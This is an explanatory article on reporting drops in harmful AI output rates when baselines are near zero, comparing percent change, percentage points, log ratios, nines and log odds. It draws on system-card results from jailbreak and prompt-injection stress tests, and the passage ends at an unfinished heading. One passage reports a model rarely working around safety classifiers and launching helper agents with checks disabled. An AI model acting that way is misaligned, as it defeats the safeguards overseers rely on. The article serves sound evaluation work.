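# Reporting reductions in harmful AI outputs when the baseline rate is near zero: percent change, log ratios and percentage points

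## What does a percentage reduction in harmful outputs measure?

A percentage reduction in harmful outputs compares how often an AI model produced something harmful before a change with how often it did so afterwards. The change can be a new model replacing an old one, or a safeguard put around an existing model, such as a filter that blocks suspicious requests. Developers often publish these comparisons in a system card, a long document describing how they tested a model. OpenAI claimed in 2025 to have cut undesired responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent. A percentage reduction works well when the earlier rate is 40 percent, but much less well when the earlier rate is a fraction of one percent, as it now is on several standard safety tests.

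### From prompts to a rate

Testers run a set of inputs through a model. Some inputs are plain requests for something harmful, and others are attacks such as jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around the model's refusals. A grader, which can be a person, a program or a model, then labels each output as harmful or not. If x outputs from n trials are harmful, the harmful-output rate is x divided by n, so 40 harmful outputs from 1,000 trials make a rate of 4 percent. When the inputs are attacks, this rate is called the attack success rate.

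Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards) reports a large test of this kind, with prompts spanning 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic publishes the harmless response rate, the share of prompts where the response did not facilitate the requested harm. Subtracting that percentage from 100 gives the harmful-output rate. Fable 5.1's harmless response rate was 94.67 percent through the API (the interface that software developers use) with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds before the user's text). Its harmful-output rate in that setting was therefore 5.33 percent.

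How bad that is depends on the grader. Anthropic deliberately grades this test conservatively to see more kinds of failure. In one case the model declined to name a dose for an injection but then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. The grading flagged many responses like this for their procedural detail, even when they actively discouraged drug use. So 5.33 percent is the rate at which the model violated Anthropic's standard, and a laxer grader would have found a lower rate in the same outputs. Other tests use other graders. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models checked each output against company policy and scored it on a metric named "not_unsafe". In Anthropic's test of agents that use a web browser, a program in the test environment verifies whether the attack worked.

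Tests also differ in what they count as a trial. In Anthropic's multi-turn tests, a second model plays a user who steers toward something harmful over several messages, and the whole conversation counts as one trial. The suite on influence operations has 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each, so n is 160. In attack tests, the attacker usually gets many tries at each scenario, so success can be counted in two ways. The attempt-level rate is the share of all attempts that succeed, and the scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. For example, a system that resists 199 of 200 attempts in every scenario has an attempt-level rate of 0.5 percent and a scenario-level rate of 100 percent.

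### Ways to state a fall

Suppose an old model gives 40 harmful outputs on 1,000 prompts and a new model gives 10 on the same prompts. The rate went from 4 percent to 1 percent. The 4 percent is the baseline, the rate with which the new one is compared. There are three common ways to express the change:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percent change | (1 − 4) ÷ 4 × 100 | −75 percent, or "a 75 percent reduction" |
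| Percentage points | 1 − 4 | −3 percentage points |
| Rate ratio | 1 ÷ 4 | 0.25 |

Percent change and the rate ratio are equivalent, since a 75 percent reduction is always a rate ratio of 0.25 and an 80 percent reduction is a ratio of 0.2. A reduction in percentage points instead measures how many fewer harmful outputs occur per hundred trials.

People often confuse "fell by 3 percent" with "fell by 3 percentage points" because the rates themselves are percentages. If a 4 percent rate falls by 3 percent, the new rate is 3.88 percent, or about one fewer harmful output per 1,000. If it falls by 3 percentage points, the new rate is 1 percent, or 30 fewer per 1,000.

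Readers can also misjudge a change when a report gives the rate of harmless responses instead of harmful ones. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's harmless response rate on the API was 94.67 percent, 1.67 percentage points below the 96.34 percent for Claude Opus 5, the company's previous release. As a percent change, the harmless rate fell by only 1.7 percent, but the harmful-output rate rose by 46 percent, from 3.66 to 5.33 percent. Both percent changes are correct, so a reader has to check which rate is being compared.

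A percent change also doesn't show the starting level. A 75 percent reduction could be a fall from 40 to 10 percent or from 0.04 to 0.01 percent. Over 100,000 conversations, the first would remove 30,000 harmful outputs and the second would remove 30. OpenAI reported the starting level for one measurement of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, but not for another. In a test on a fixed set of messages, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its replacement, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, a fall of 64 percent. For its early measurement on live traffic, the company reported only that sycophancy fell by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying ones, so readers can't tell how common it was before or after.

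The baseline for a percentage reduction can be an earlier model or the same model without a safeguard, but it needs to come from the same version of the test, because updates to the test can change the measured rate even when the model stays the same. In July 2026, the system card for Claude Opus 5 reported that an older model, Claude Fable 5, had a harmless response rate of 98.51 percent on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. Two months later, Anthropic reported 99.54 percent for the same model on the same service, and attributed such shifts to routine updates of the evaluation. The baseline rate of harmful responses had thus dropped from 1.49 to 0.46 percent. Fable 5.1 scored 0.47 percent on this measure in September, which would be a 68 percent reduction from Fable 5's July rate but is no reduction from its September rate, the proper baseline.

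### Why baselines are now often near zero

That last example was possible only because the rates were so small, and such rates are now normal on the older kind of safety test. Testers call a test saturated when models score so close to perfect that it no longer distinguishes between them. In August 2025, OpenAI said that recent models score almost perfectly on its standard test of disallowed content, and that the test "no longer provides a useful signal of incremental changes". It said it would soon stop publishing the results.

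Anthropic's 2026 figures look similar in several areas. Claude Opus 5 gave harmless responses to 100 percent of single-turn harmful requests about child safety, a benchmark Anthropic described as saturated. On single-turn prompts about suicide and self-harm, the same model scored 99.28 percent through the API and 100 percent on claude.ai. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports 99.90 percent on child safety through the API and 99.53 percent across all policy areas on claude.ai. The system prompt that claude.ai adds raised that last figure considerably, since the model scored 94.67 percent without it. The models therefore score above 99 percent on some tests in some settings, but not in general.

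Some jailbreak tests have reached the same region. OpenAI took known jailbreaks, inserted them into prompts from its refusal test, and compared gpt-5-thinking with its predecessor, o3. Turned into harmful-output rates, the results are:

| Prompts | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Percent change | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 1.5% | 0.5% | −67 | −1.0 |
| Violence | 0.8% | 0.1% | −88 | −0.7 |
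| Abuse, disinformation, hate | 0.5% | 0.1% | −80 | −0.4 |
| Sexual content | 0.9% | 0.5% | −44 | −0.4 |

OpenAI wrote that the new model "generally performs on par" with the old one, though it could have used these scores to claim "up to 88 percent fewer successful jailbreaks." The restraint seems right. The scores are published to three decimals, so rounding alone could put the 0.1 percent anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15 percent. The table also doesn't give the number of prompts, so readers can't tell how many outputs that percentage represents.

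Rates can also be low because the behavior itself is rare in real use, and a harder test does not fix that. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the new model, it found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions, including very rare cases where it launched helper agents with those checks disabled. OpenAI noted that situations involving emotional dependency are hard to measure partly because they appear to be uncommon.

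### Tests where the rates are still high

Developers have responded to the saturation of fixed test sets by making the tests harder. OpenAI added a set of long, multi-turn conversations modeled on real use, and in its category for threatening hate speech the model o4-mini scored 0.724, a harmful-output rate of nearly 28 percent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, includes new, harder safeguard tests. By September 2026 OpenAI was comparing GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on challenging requests drawn from production and from red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses. On a set of jailbreaks aimed at getting help with cyberattacks, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and Sol 59 percent. If every request a model did not refuse counts as a failure, the failure rate fell from 41 percent for Sol to 8.5 percent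 for Astra. That is a reduction of 79 percent, or 32.5 percentage points, and the two figures give much the same impression.

The highest rates come from adaptive attacks, in which the attacker learns from how models respond and refines the attack. Anthropic tests prompt injection with Shade, an adaptive attack tool from the security company Gray Swan. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. In the coding test, the newest version of Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 56.87 percent of attempts against Fable 5.1 without the safeguards specific to prompt injection, and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. An older version of Shade had succeeded in 9.26 percent of attempts.

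These are stress tests, and Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely get to train on their exact target and then try 200 times. The figure also describes the system more than a single model, because filters sent about 64 percent of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through that model. Still, a baseline of 57 percent is high enough for an ordinary percentage reduction to be informative.

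Shade's success rate was back near zero on a different task, in which agents operated a computer through its graphical interface. It succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 2 of 2,800 attempts (0.07 percent) and against Opus 5 with extended thinking in 5 (0.18 percent). Extended thinking is a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts. Fable 5.1's rate is 60 percent lower, which is a rate ratio of 0.4 and a difference of 0.11 percentage points, but Anthropic considers the two results indistinguishable from noise. On child safety, the percent change is undefined because the predecessor, Mythos 5, had a measured harmful-output rate of zero on the API, compared with 0.10 percent for Fable 5.1. Which summary of a change can a reader trust when x is a handful or zero: the percent change, the difference in percentage points, or something like the log ratio, the logarithm of the rate ratio?

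## Why does percent change become unstable near zero?

Percent change is unreliable near zero for four reasons. Two are arithmetic and would remain even if testers knew the true rates. Dividing by a small baseline magnifies small differences, and a fall can't exceed 100 percent, while a rise can reach thousands of percent. The other two come from counting few events. Each harmful output shifts the result by a large step, and the baseline is itself a measurement, so a second run of the same test would probably give a different one.

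### Dividing by a small number

Take a safeguard that prevents one harmful output per 1,000 trials, a fall of 0.1 percentage points. Its percentage reduction depends entirely on where the rate started:

| Baseline | New rate | Percent change |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 39.9% | −0.25 |
| 5% | 4.9% | −2 |
| 0.5% | 0.4% | −20 |
| 0.1% | 0% | −100 |

The safeguard prevents the same number of harmful outputs in every row. In general, if the new rate shifts by d percentage points, the percent change shifts by 100 × d ÷ b, where b is the baseline in percent. With a baseline of 0.1 percent, a shift of 0.01 percentage points changes a 50 percent reduction to 40 or 60 percent. Many small changes, such as replacing a few prompts, can shift a rate by that much.

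The coding test in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 has an example of this instability. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5, with extended thinking off, with and without probes, a safeguard that inspects what an agent's tools return before the model acts on it. Against the older version of Shade, adding the probes appeared to make things worse, as the attack success rate rose from 0.15 to 0.20 percent, a relative increase of 33 percent. Against the newer and stronger version, the rate fell from 40.30 to 37.51 percent, a relative decrease of only 7 percent.

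Each run had 8,000 attempts, so the 33 percent rise is about 4 extra successful attacks (from 12 to 16), while the 7 percent fall is about 223 fewer. Someone who saw only the two percent changes would conclude that the probes do more harm than good.

### A fall stops at 100 percent and a rise does not

In the computer-use test, Fable 5.1 had 2 events and Opus 5 had 5. It is equally correct to say that Fable 5.1's rate was 60 percent lower or that Opus 5's was 150 percent higher, though the second sounds much more dramatic.

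Percent change is asymmetric between rises and falls at any baseline, but the asymmetry is greater near zero. A rate can't go above 100 percent, so a 40 percent baseline can rise by at most 150 percent, while a 0.1 percent baseline can rise by up to 99,900 percent. The largest possible fall is 100 percent in both cases.

As a result, equal rises and falls in counts don't cancel when someone averages their percent changes. If a new model goes from 5 harmful outputs to 2 in one policy area and from 2 to 5 in another, the total stays at 7, but the average percent change is +45 percent. Chance alone can have the same effect. If two equally safe models each have even odds of producing 2 or 5 harmful outputs, the four possible pairings give changes of 0, −60, +150 and 0 percent, which average to a rise of 22.5 percent. An average of percent changes over many categories with few harmful outputs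 therefore tends to show a regression even when nothing has changed.

The 100 percent cap also makes large improvements look similar. If 100 attacks succeed at baseline, a 90 percent reduction leaves 10 and a 99 percent reduction leaves 1, which is a tenth as many.

### Few events, large steps

If the baseline has five events and the new model is tested on the same number of trials, each event changes the percent reduction by 20 points, so the only possible reductions are 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent. The steps shrink to 2 points with 50 baseline events and to 0.2 points with 500.

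When a single successful attack shifts the percent change this much, the decision whether to count it can change the headline figure. One of the two successful attacks in Fable 5.1's computer-use test came through the older fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reasonably counts it because users get the whole system. An analyst comparing only the new model with Opus 5 might exclude it, which would raise the reduction from 60 percent to about 80 percent.

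The same problem appears in Anthropic's July system card for Opus 5. In one configuration of the computer-use test, the attack success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.43 percent after the company switched on the probes, a relative increase of 9 percent. Anthropic explained that the difference was one additional success in 2,800 attempts (12 instead of 11) and could not be distinguished from noise.

Rounding makes the steps even coarser. The July card also reports results on a benchmark of prompt injections that Gray Swan collected through public attack competitions. A single attempt succeeded 0.5 percent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.2 percent against Opus 5. These rates, rounded to one decimal place, give a 60 percent reduction, but the unrounded rates could give anything from 44 to 73 percent. When attackers got 15 attempts, the rates were 5.5 and 2.0 percent, and the same rounding leaves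 a range of only 62 to 65 percent.

In September, Fable 5.1's reported success rate for a single attempt on an updated version of this benchmark was 0.1 percent. The accompanying text lists 5 successes in 7,124 runs, which is 0.07 percent.

Efird (2024), in *Epidemiology of Rounding Error*, gives an invented medical example in which rounding reverses a decision. A patient foundation will switch to a new cancer test only if it reduces the risk of death by 50 percent. The two tests have rounded risk figures of 1.6 and 1.1. Their ratio is 1.45, which Efird reads as a 45 percent reduction, so the foundation rejects the switch. The unrounded figures, 1.644 and 1.077, give 53 percent, so the foundation would accept it. Efird divides by the smaller risk, but percentage reductions in this field are usually measured from the larger one. That would make the unrounded reduction about 34 percent, so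 the asymmetry of percent change matters in this example too. Rounding can distort percent change even more for a rate printed as 0.1 percent, which has one significant digit where Efird's inputs had two.

### Noise in the baseline

The number of harmful outputs can vary by chance even when testers run every prompt in a fixed set. Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues, in *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality*, say that even a complete count of a country's deaths is one of many results that could have arisen under the same circumstances. The same reasoning applies at least as well to language models, which usually choose their words partly at random and can refuse a request on one run and comply on the next.

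For rare events, the size of this noise has a simple form. If a count has D events, its standard error, the typical size of its chance error, is the square root of D. Dividing by D gives the relative standard error:

100 × √(1/D) percent

The relative standard error of a rare-event count is roughly 1/√(number of events), which is 4.5 percent for 500 events, 10 percent for 100 and 45 percent for 5. The number of trials doesn't appear in the formula.

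When the baseline is only five successful attacks, chance alone can produce a large percent change. Suppose a model's true rate would produce an average of five successful attacks per 2,800 attempts. If testers repeated the test without changing anything, about one run in eight would have two or fewer successes, which would look like a reduction of at least 60 percent from a baseline of five. About as many runs would have eight or more, which would look like a rise of at least 60 percent.

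By Kochanek and colleagues' method for small counts, a count of five has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.6 to 11.7. If the baseline varies over that range while Fable 5.1's count stays fixed at two, as if it had no noise, the percent change ranges from a 23 percent rise to an 83 percent fall.

Opus 5's own results have changed by about this much. In July, with extended thinking, its attack success rate on the computer-use test was 0.54 percent, or 15 successes in 2,800 attempts. In September it was 0.18 percent, or 5 successes. Against the July figure, Fable 5.1's two successes would be an 87 percent reduction instead of a 60 percent one. Chance probably doesn't fully explain the change in Opus 5's results. If attempts were independent, a gap as wide as 15 to 5 would occur by chance only about 4 percent of the time. Anthropic had also changed the setup by including the fallback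 to an older model in the September runs. The September figure is the right baseline for Fable 5.1, but it is still based on only five successes.

### Working through two successes against five

The calculation so far treated Fable 5.1's result as exact. A proper interval has to allow for chance in both counts, and the usual method works with the logarithm of the rate ratio. Call the new model's successes x₁ out of n₁ attempts and the baseline's x₂ out of n₂. Then:

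1. The log of a ratio is a difference, so ln(rate ratio) = ln(x₁/n₁) − ln(x₂/n₂). If the two measurements are independent, the variances (squared standard errors) of the two terms add up.
2. A rate p measured on n independent trials has variance p(1 − p)/n.
3. Taking the logarithm multiplies a small error in p by 1/p, because 1/p is the slope of ln p. The variance of ln p is therefore about p(1 − p)/n divided by p², which simplifies to (1 − p)/(np).
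4. Replacing p with the measured x/n turns this into 1/x − 1/n.

Adding the two variances and taking the square root gives:

standard error of ln(rate ratio) = √(1/x₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/x₂ − 1/n₂)

*An Epidemiologic Approach for Estimating Risk Reduction and Asymptotic Power* derives the formula in the same way. The formula is common in medical research. For instance, *Increasing rates of laparoscopic gastrointestinal surgery* uses it to compare surgical infection rates in Japan.

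For Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, the rate ratio is 0.4 and its logarithm is −0.916. The standard error of the logarithm is √(1/2 − 1/2,800 + 1/5 − 1/2,800), or 0.836. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 1.639, to each side, so it runs from −2.555 to 0.723. Exponentiating these limits gives rate ratios from 0.078 to 2.06.

The 95 percent interval for the "60 percent reduction" runs from a 92 percent reduction to a 106 percent increase. Shade could succeed against Fable 5.1 less than a tenth as often as against Opus 5, or about twice as often.

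The formula is an approximation for large counts, so it is unreliable when one of the counts is only two. An exact test avoids this problem. Both systems faced the same number of attempts, so if they were equally vulnerable, each of the seven successes would be equally likely to occur on either system, like seven tosses of a fair coin. Of the 128 possible sequences, 58 split at least as unevenly as 5 to 2 in either direction. The p-value is therefore 58/128, or about 0.45, which means two equally vulnerable systems would produce a gap at least this large nearly half the time. An exact interval based on the same reasoning is wider than the approximate one, ranging from about a 96 percent fall to a 144 percent rise.

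Even these figures overstate the precision, because they treat all 2,800 attempts as independent. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, and all five successes against Opus 5 came from one scenario. Anthropic correctly concluded that the difference is indistinguishable from noise, and a headline of "60 percent fewer successful attacks" would have been indefensible.

### The number of events matters more than the rate

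Suppose Shade had instead succeeded 500 times against the old system and 200 times against the new one, again in 2,800 attempts each. The reduction is still 60 percent, but the standard error of the log ratio drops from 0.836 to 0.079, and the 95 percent interval for the reduction runs from 53 to 66 percent.

It's tempting to credit the higher rates for this, since 500 in 2,800 is nearly 18 percent. Changing the number of attempts separates the two explanations:

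| Old system | New system | Rates | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 28 | 2 of 28 | 17.9% to 7.1% | 60% | 92% fall to 89% rise |
| 5 of 2,800 | 2 of 2,800 | 0.18% to 0.07% | 60% | 92% fall to 106% rise |
| 500 of 2,800 | 200 of 2,800 | 17.9% to 7.1% | 60% | 53% to 66% fall |
| 500 of 280,000 | 200 of 280,000 | 0.18% to 0.07% | 60% | 53% to 66% fall |

A baseline of 0.18 percent that rests on 500 events is far more useful than a baseline of 18 percent that rests on five. For rare events, the 1/n terms in the formula are tiny next to the 1/x terms, so the counts of successes determine almost all of the uncertainty. If testers doubled the attempts to 5,600 per system and still saw only two and five successes, the standard error would stay at 0.836. Low rates cause trouble in practice because they produce few events in a test of ordinary size.

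The September computer-use results include a comparison with a larger baseline. Shade succeeded in 70 of 2,800 attempts (2.50 percent) against the older Fable 5. It succeeded twice against Fable 5.1, a 97 percent reduction, with an interval from 88 to 99 percent. The comparison with Opus 5 uses the same count of two for Fable 5.1, but this one supports a strong claim because every value in the interval is a large reduction. The exact size of the remaining risk is still very uncertain, since the limits correspond to rate ratios of 0.116 and 0.007. Accounting for the clustering of attempts within scenarios would widen this interval too, but it starts far from zero change.

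Health statisticians use the same logic to decide which rates to publish. For data through 2022, the US National Center for Health Statistics printed an asterisk in place of any death rate based on fewer than 20 deaths, a limit that Kochanek and colleagues call "convenient, if somewhat arbitrary". Starting with the 2023 data, the minimum is 10 deaths, and the Center also withholds a rate if its 95 percent interval is wider than 160 percent of the rate itself. Neither condition sets a minimum for the rate. Under this rule, the Center would publish Fable 5's attack success rate but replace those of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 with asterisks.

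## Does a log ratio solve the problem?

A log ratio, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new rate to the baseline rate, solves part of the problem. Unlike percent change, it treats rises and falls symmetrically, allows successive reductions to be added, and has more symmetric confidence intervals. It doesn't fix the shortage of events, which is the main problem near zero, and a small baseline still magnifies small differences. When the new count is zero, the log ratio is worse than percent change because it has no finite value.

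### What counts as a measure of relative change

Economists worked out much of the theory while looking for better ways to report prices and exchange rates. Vartia (1976), in *Relative Changes and Index Numbers*, defined an indicator of relative change as a function C(x, y) of a positive old value x and a positive new value y that meets four conditions:

1. It is zero only when x and y are equal.
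2. It is positive when y is larger than x and negative when y is smaller.
3. It is continuous, and it increases with y when x stays fixed.
4. It doesn't depend on the unit of measurement, so C(ax, ay) = C(x, y) for every positive a.

The plain difference y − x meets every condition except unit independence. A fall from 4 to 1 percent is a difference of 3 when the rates are in percent but 30 when they are per thousand.

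Unit independence means that C(x, y) can depend only on the ratio y/x, because setting a to 1/x turns C(x, y) into C(1, y/x). Any indicator that meets the conditions therefore gives the same value for a fall from 40 to 10 percent as for a fall from 0.04 to 0.01 percent.

That still leaves many candidates. Tornqvist, Vartia and Vartia (1980), in *How Should Relative Changes Be Measured?*, listed ten, which differ in what they divide the difference y − x by. Here are five of them, multiplied by 100, for a rate that falls from 10 to 1 percent and then goes back up:

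| What the difference is divided by | 10% to 1% | 1% to 10% | Any rate to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rate (ordinary percent change) | −90 | +900 | −100 |
| Arithmetic mean of the two rates | −164 | +164 | −200 |
| Larger rate | −90 | +90 | −100 |
| Smaller rate | −900 | +900 | no finite value |
| Logarithmic mean (the log ratio) | −230 | +230 | no finite value |

Of the five measures, only ordinary percent change gives a rise and the equivalent fall different sizes. This mattered to Tornqvist and colleagues because Finland had devalued its currency ten times since the Second World War, and people kept confusing a 25 percent rise in the value of foreign currencies with the equivalent 20 percent fall in the value of the Finnish mark. Any of the other four measures would have given the rise and the fall the same size.

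### Why only the logarithm adds up

Additivity is harder to get than symmetry. Suppose a filter on incoming requests cuts the harmful-output rate by 80 percent, and a filter on outgoing responses then cuts what remains by another 80 percent. The rate falls to 20 percent of its original value and then to 4 percent, a 96 percent reduction. Adding the two percent changes would give −160 percent, which is impossible. Vartia gives the correct rule for combining them, which is to multiply the later change by the fraction of the rate left after the earlier one: −80 + 0.2 × (−80) = −96.

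The arithmetic-mean version is no better. Each cut scores −133 on that scale, so the two scores sum to −267, which is beyond the scale's limit of −200. The correct score for the combined cut is −185.

With logarithms the sum works. Each cut is ln(0.2), or −1.609, and the two together are −3.219, which is ln(0.04). The logarithm is also the only indicator that both adds up this way and agrees with percent change when changes are small. The argument takes three steps:

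1. Write H(p) for the value that an indicator gives to a ratio p. If one change multiplies the rate by p and the next multiplies it by q, the overall ratio is pq, so additivity requires H(pq) = H(p) + H(q).
2. Repeating the same change n times then gives H(pⁿ) = n × H(p). Equal multiplications have to produce equal steps, and the only continuous functions that do this for all ratios are multiples of the logarithm, c × ln(p).
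3. When p is close to 1, ln(p) is close to p − 1, which is the ordinary relative change. An indicator that matches percent change for small changes must therefore have c = 1.

Symmetry follows from additivity. If a rate falls and then returns to its old level, the overall change is zero, so the fall and the rise must be equal in size and opposite in sign.

Vartia concluded that the log ratio was the only indicator "recommendable for scientific use". Chatfield, Marquart-Wilson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mean relative error and standard relative deviation* that researchers in medical statistics and psychophysics, working independently of economists, also proposed it as the best definition of a relative difference.

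The log ratio is a relative change that divides the difference between the old and new rates by their logarithmic mean. For two different rates x and y, this mean is (y − x) ÷ ln(y/x), and it always lies between them. For a fall from 4 to 1 percent it is 2.16 percent, a little above the geometric mean of 2 and below the arithmetic mean of 2.5. Dividing the drop of 3 percentage points by 2.16 gives 1.39, which is the log ratio apart from its sign.

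As the new rate approaches zero, the logarithmic mean also approaches zero, so the log ratio grows in magnitude without limit. The arithmetic mean can't drop below half the baseline, so the measure based on it can't go below −200.

### Log points, log-10 reductions and nines

Multiplying a log ratio by 100 gives log points, which are nearly the same as percentages when changes are small. Cole and Altman, in *Percentage differences, symmetry, and natural logarithms*, use the average heights of men and women as an example. Women are 7.7 percent shorter than men, and men are 8.4 percent taller than women, but the gap is 8.04 log points in both directions. For the large reductions that AI developers report, the two scales have little in common:

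| Reduction | Rate ratio | Log points | Log-10 reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | −11 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.5 | −69 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.2 | −161 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.1 | −230 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.01 | −461 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | −691 | 3 |
| 100% | 0 | no finite value | no finite value |

One advantage of the log ratio, visible in the lower rows, is that going from a 90 to a 99 percent reduction is as large a change in log points as going from no reduction to 90 percent.

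The last column uses base-10 logarithms, so each whole unit is a further tenfold reduction. Microbiologists use the same scale for disinfectants, where a "2-log reduction" leaves one in a hundred of the original microbes. The decibel, used for sound, is also based on base-10 logarithms, but its units are a tenth the size. Dividing log points by 230 and dropping the minus sign gives the log-10 reduction.

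"Nines" apply the base-10 logarithm to a single rate instead of a change. *Nines of safety* (Tao, 2021) defines the number of nines as −log₁₀ of the failure rate, so 90 percent safe is one nine, 99 percent is two and 99.9 percent is three. The scale spreads out the high percentages, where safety differences lie. The gap between 98 and 99 percent safe is 0.3 nines, compared with 0.01 between 50 and 51 percent. A change in nines equals the log-10 reduction of the failure rate.

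For example, the harmful-output rate for Claude Fable 5.1 was 5.33 percent (1.27 nines) on the API without a system prompt and 0.47 percent (2.33 nines) on claude.ai. Moving to claude.ai's system prompt therefore adds slightly more than one nine, which is the same as a 91 percent reduction or −243 log points. Anthropic gives margins of error of 0.73 percentage points for the API and 0.08 for claude.ai. Even if the true rates were at the ends of those margins that make the gap smallest, 4.60 and 0.55 percent, the reduction would be 88 percent.

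Nines are useful for combining layers of protection because, under Tao's rule, they add up if the layers fail independently. If 1 percent of attacks succeed against a model (two nines) and a separate filter misses one harmful response in ten (one nine), the whole system has three nines, a failure rate of 0.1 percent. But it is doubtful that AI safeguards fail independently. An attack written in an obscure language or code may get past both the model and the filter, and a filter that misses every harmful response the model produces adds no nines.

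A report that gives a number of nines also needs to state how many attempts it covers. Ten independent attempts, each with a 0.1 percent chance of success, have about a 1 percent chance of at least one success, which reduces the number of nines from three to two. As Tao notes, the reduction is smaller when the attempts are correlated. For example, if most workers never fail at a task and the rest always do, asking the same worker to repeat it adds no risk.

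### The same noise on a new scale

Switching to a different unit-free indicator doesn't make the estimate of the ratio more precise, because all such indicators depend only on that ratio. A percent change of −60 always converts to −92 log points, whether successful attacks fell from 5 to 2 or from 500 to 200, and the sampling error is converted with it.

In Anthropic's computer-use test, Fable 5.1 had 2 successes and Claude Opus 5 had 5, a 60 percent reduction with a 95 percent interval from a 92 percent fall to a 106 percent rise. The interval extends 32 points below the estimate and 166 above it. In log points, the estimate is −92 and the interval runs from −255 to +72, about 164 on each side. This symmetry makes the interval easier to draw and to combine with other results, but it still contains the same rate ratios, including 1, which means no change.

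Swapping the two systems makes the benefit of the log ratio clearer. Opus 5's rate was 150 percent higher than Fable 5.1's, with an interval from 51 percent lower to 1,187 percent higher. That sounds much more extreme than the original comparison, although only the baseline has changed. In log points, the difference is +92, with an interval from −72 to +255, so the swap only flips the signs.

Log ratios also fix the averaging problem, since a fall from 5 harmful outputs to 2 and a rise from 2 to 5 are −92 and +92 log points, which average to zero. But the average can be calculated only if every category has at least one harmful output in both runs, and categories with low counts often don't. If a model averages two harmful outputs per run in a category, about one run in seven will have none.

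Against a baseline of five events, the log ratio is in one respect less steady than percent change:

| New count | Percent change | Log points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −20 | −22 |
| 3 | −40 | −51 |
| 2 | −60 | −92 |
| 1 | −80 | −161 |
| 0 | −100 | no finite value |

A log ratio does not give a more stable headline number when there are only a handful of events. Each event removed shifts the percent change by the same amount, but the shift in log points grows as the count falls: 22 for the first event removed, 69 for the step from two events to one, and infinite for the step from one to zero. Leaving out the one success against Fable 5.1 that came through the fallback model would change the result from −92 to −161 log points.

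The people who recommend log ratios mostly had other data in mind. Cole and Altman describe the method as generally useful for positive, continuous measurements, such as those in biochemistry and the study of body size. Heights are never zero and don't come from counting a few events, and prices are similar. A harmful-output rate on a saturated test can be zero, and it can depend on only two or three events.

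### Log odds and the choice between safe and harmful

A log ratio also still depends on which outcome an evaluator counts. If a model's rate of harmless responses rises from 99.5 to 99.9 percent, the harmless share grows by 0.4 percent and the harmful share falls by 80 percent. The corresponding log ratios are +0.4 and −161 log points, so taking logarithms does not bring the two descriptions closer together.

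The log odds ratio removes this difference. The odds of an outcome are its rate divided by the rate of everything else. When 99.5 percent of outputs are harmless, the odds of a harmless output are 99.5 to 0.5, or 199 to 1. At 99.9 percent, they are 999 to 1. The odds increase by a factor of 5.02, and the natural logarithm of 5.02 is 1.61. Using the odds of a harmful output instead inverts both odds, so the ratio becomes 1 ÷ 5.02 and its logarithm is −1.61.

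| | Safe outputs | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Old rate | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| New rate | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Percent change | +0.4 | −80 |
| Log ratio | +0.004 | −1.61 |
| Log odds ratio | +1.61 | −1.61 |

The forum post *upper bounds on tolerable risk* uses base-10 log odds because probabilities such as 0.9999 are hard to read. A 99.99 percent chance of safety becomes about 4, roughly its number of nines. The sign flips here too when the same risk is stated as a 0.01 percent chance of failure, which becomes about −4.

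When harmful outputs are rare, the safe rate is almost 1, so dividing the harmful rate by it changes little. The log odds ratio is then nearly equal to the log ratio of the harmful rates. In this example, their absolute values are 1.613 and 1.609. An evaluator who already reports harmful-output rates gains little from using the log odds ratio when those rates are near zero.

At higher rates the two measures differ, which can mislead readers. Chatfield and colleagues imagine a trial in which 50 of 100 patients have a bad outcome with standard care and 30 of 100 with a new treatment. The new treatment lowers the risk by 40 percent but lowers the odds by 57 percent, from 1 to 0.43. The log odds ratio is −0.85, with a 95 percent interval from −1.42 to −0.27.

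Under Chatfield and colleagues' definition, this result could be written as a relative difference in odds of −85 percent, with an interval from −142 to −27 percent. That would be a bad idea in a safety report. Most readers would think "−85 percent" meant an 85 percent reduction, when the odds fell by 57 percent and the risk by 40 percent, and they would think "−142 percent" was a mistake. Tornqvist and colleagues avoided some of this confusion by proposing a separate symbol for log percentages, and the term "log points" serves the same purpose.

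Like every measure here, the log odds ratio can be calculated to two decimals even when the true change is very uncertain. On Anthropic's single-turn child safety test, Fable 5.1's harmful-output rate was 0.10 percent on the API and 0.02 percent on claude.ai. This is again an 80 percent fall and a log odds change of −1.61. But the margins of error are 0.15 and 0.05 percentage points, each larger than the corresponding rate, and the data are compatible with no difference between the settings.

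### Measures that stay finite at zero

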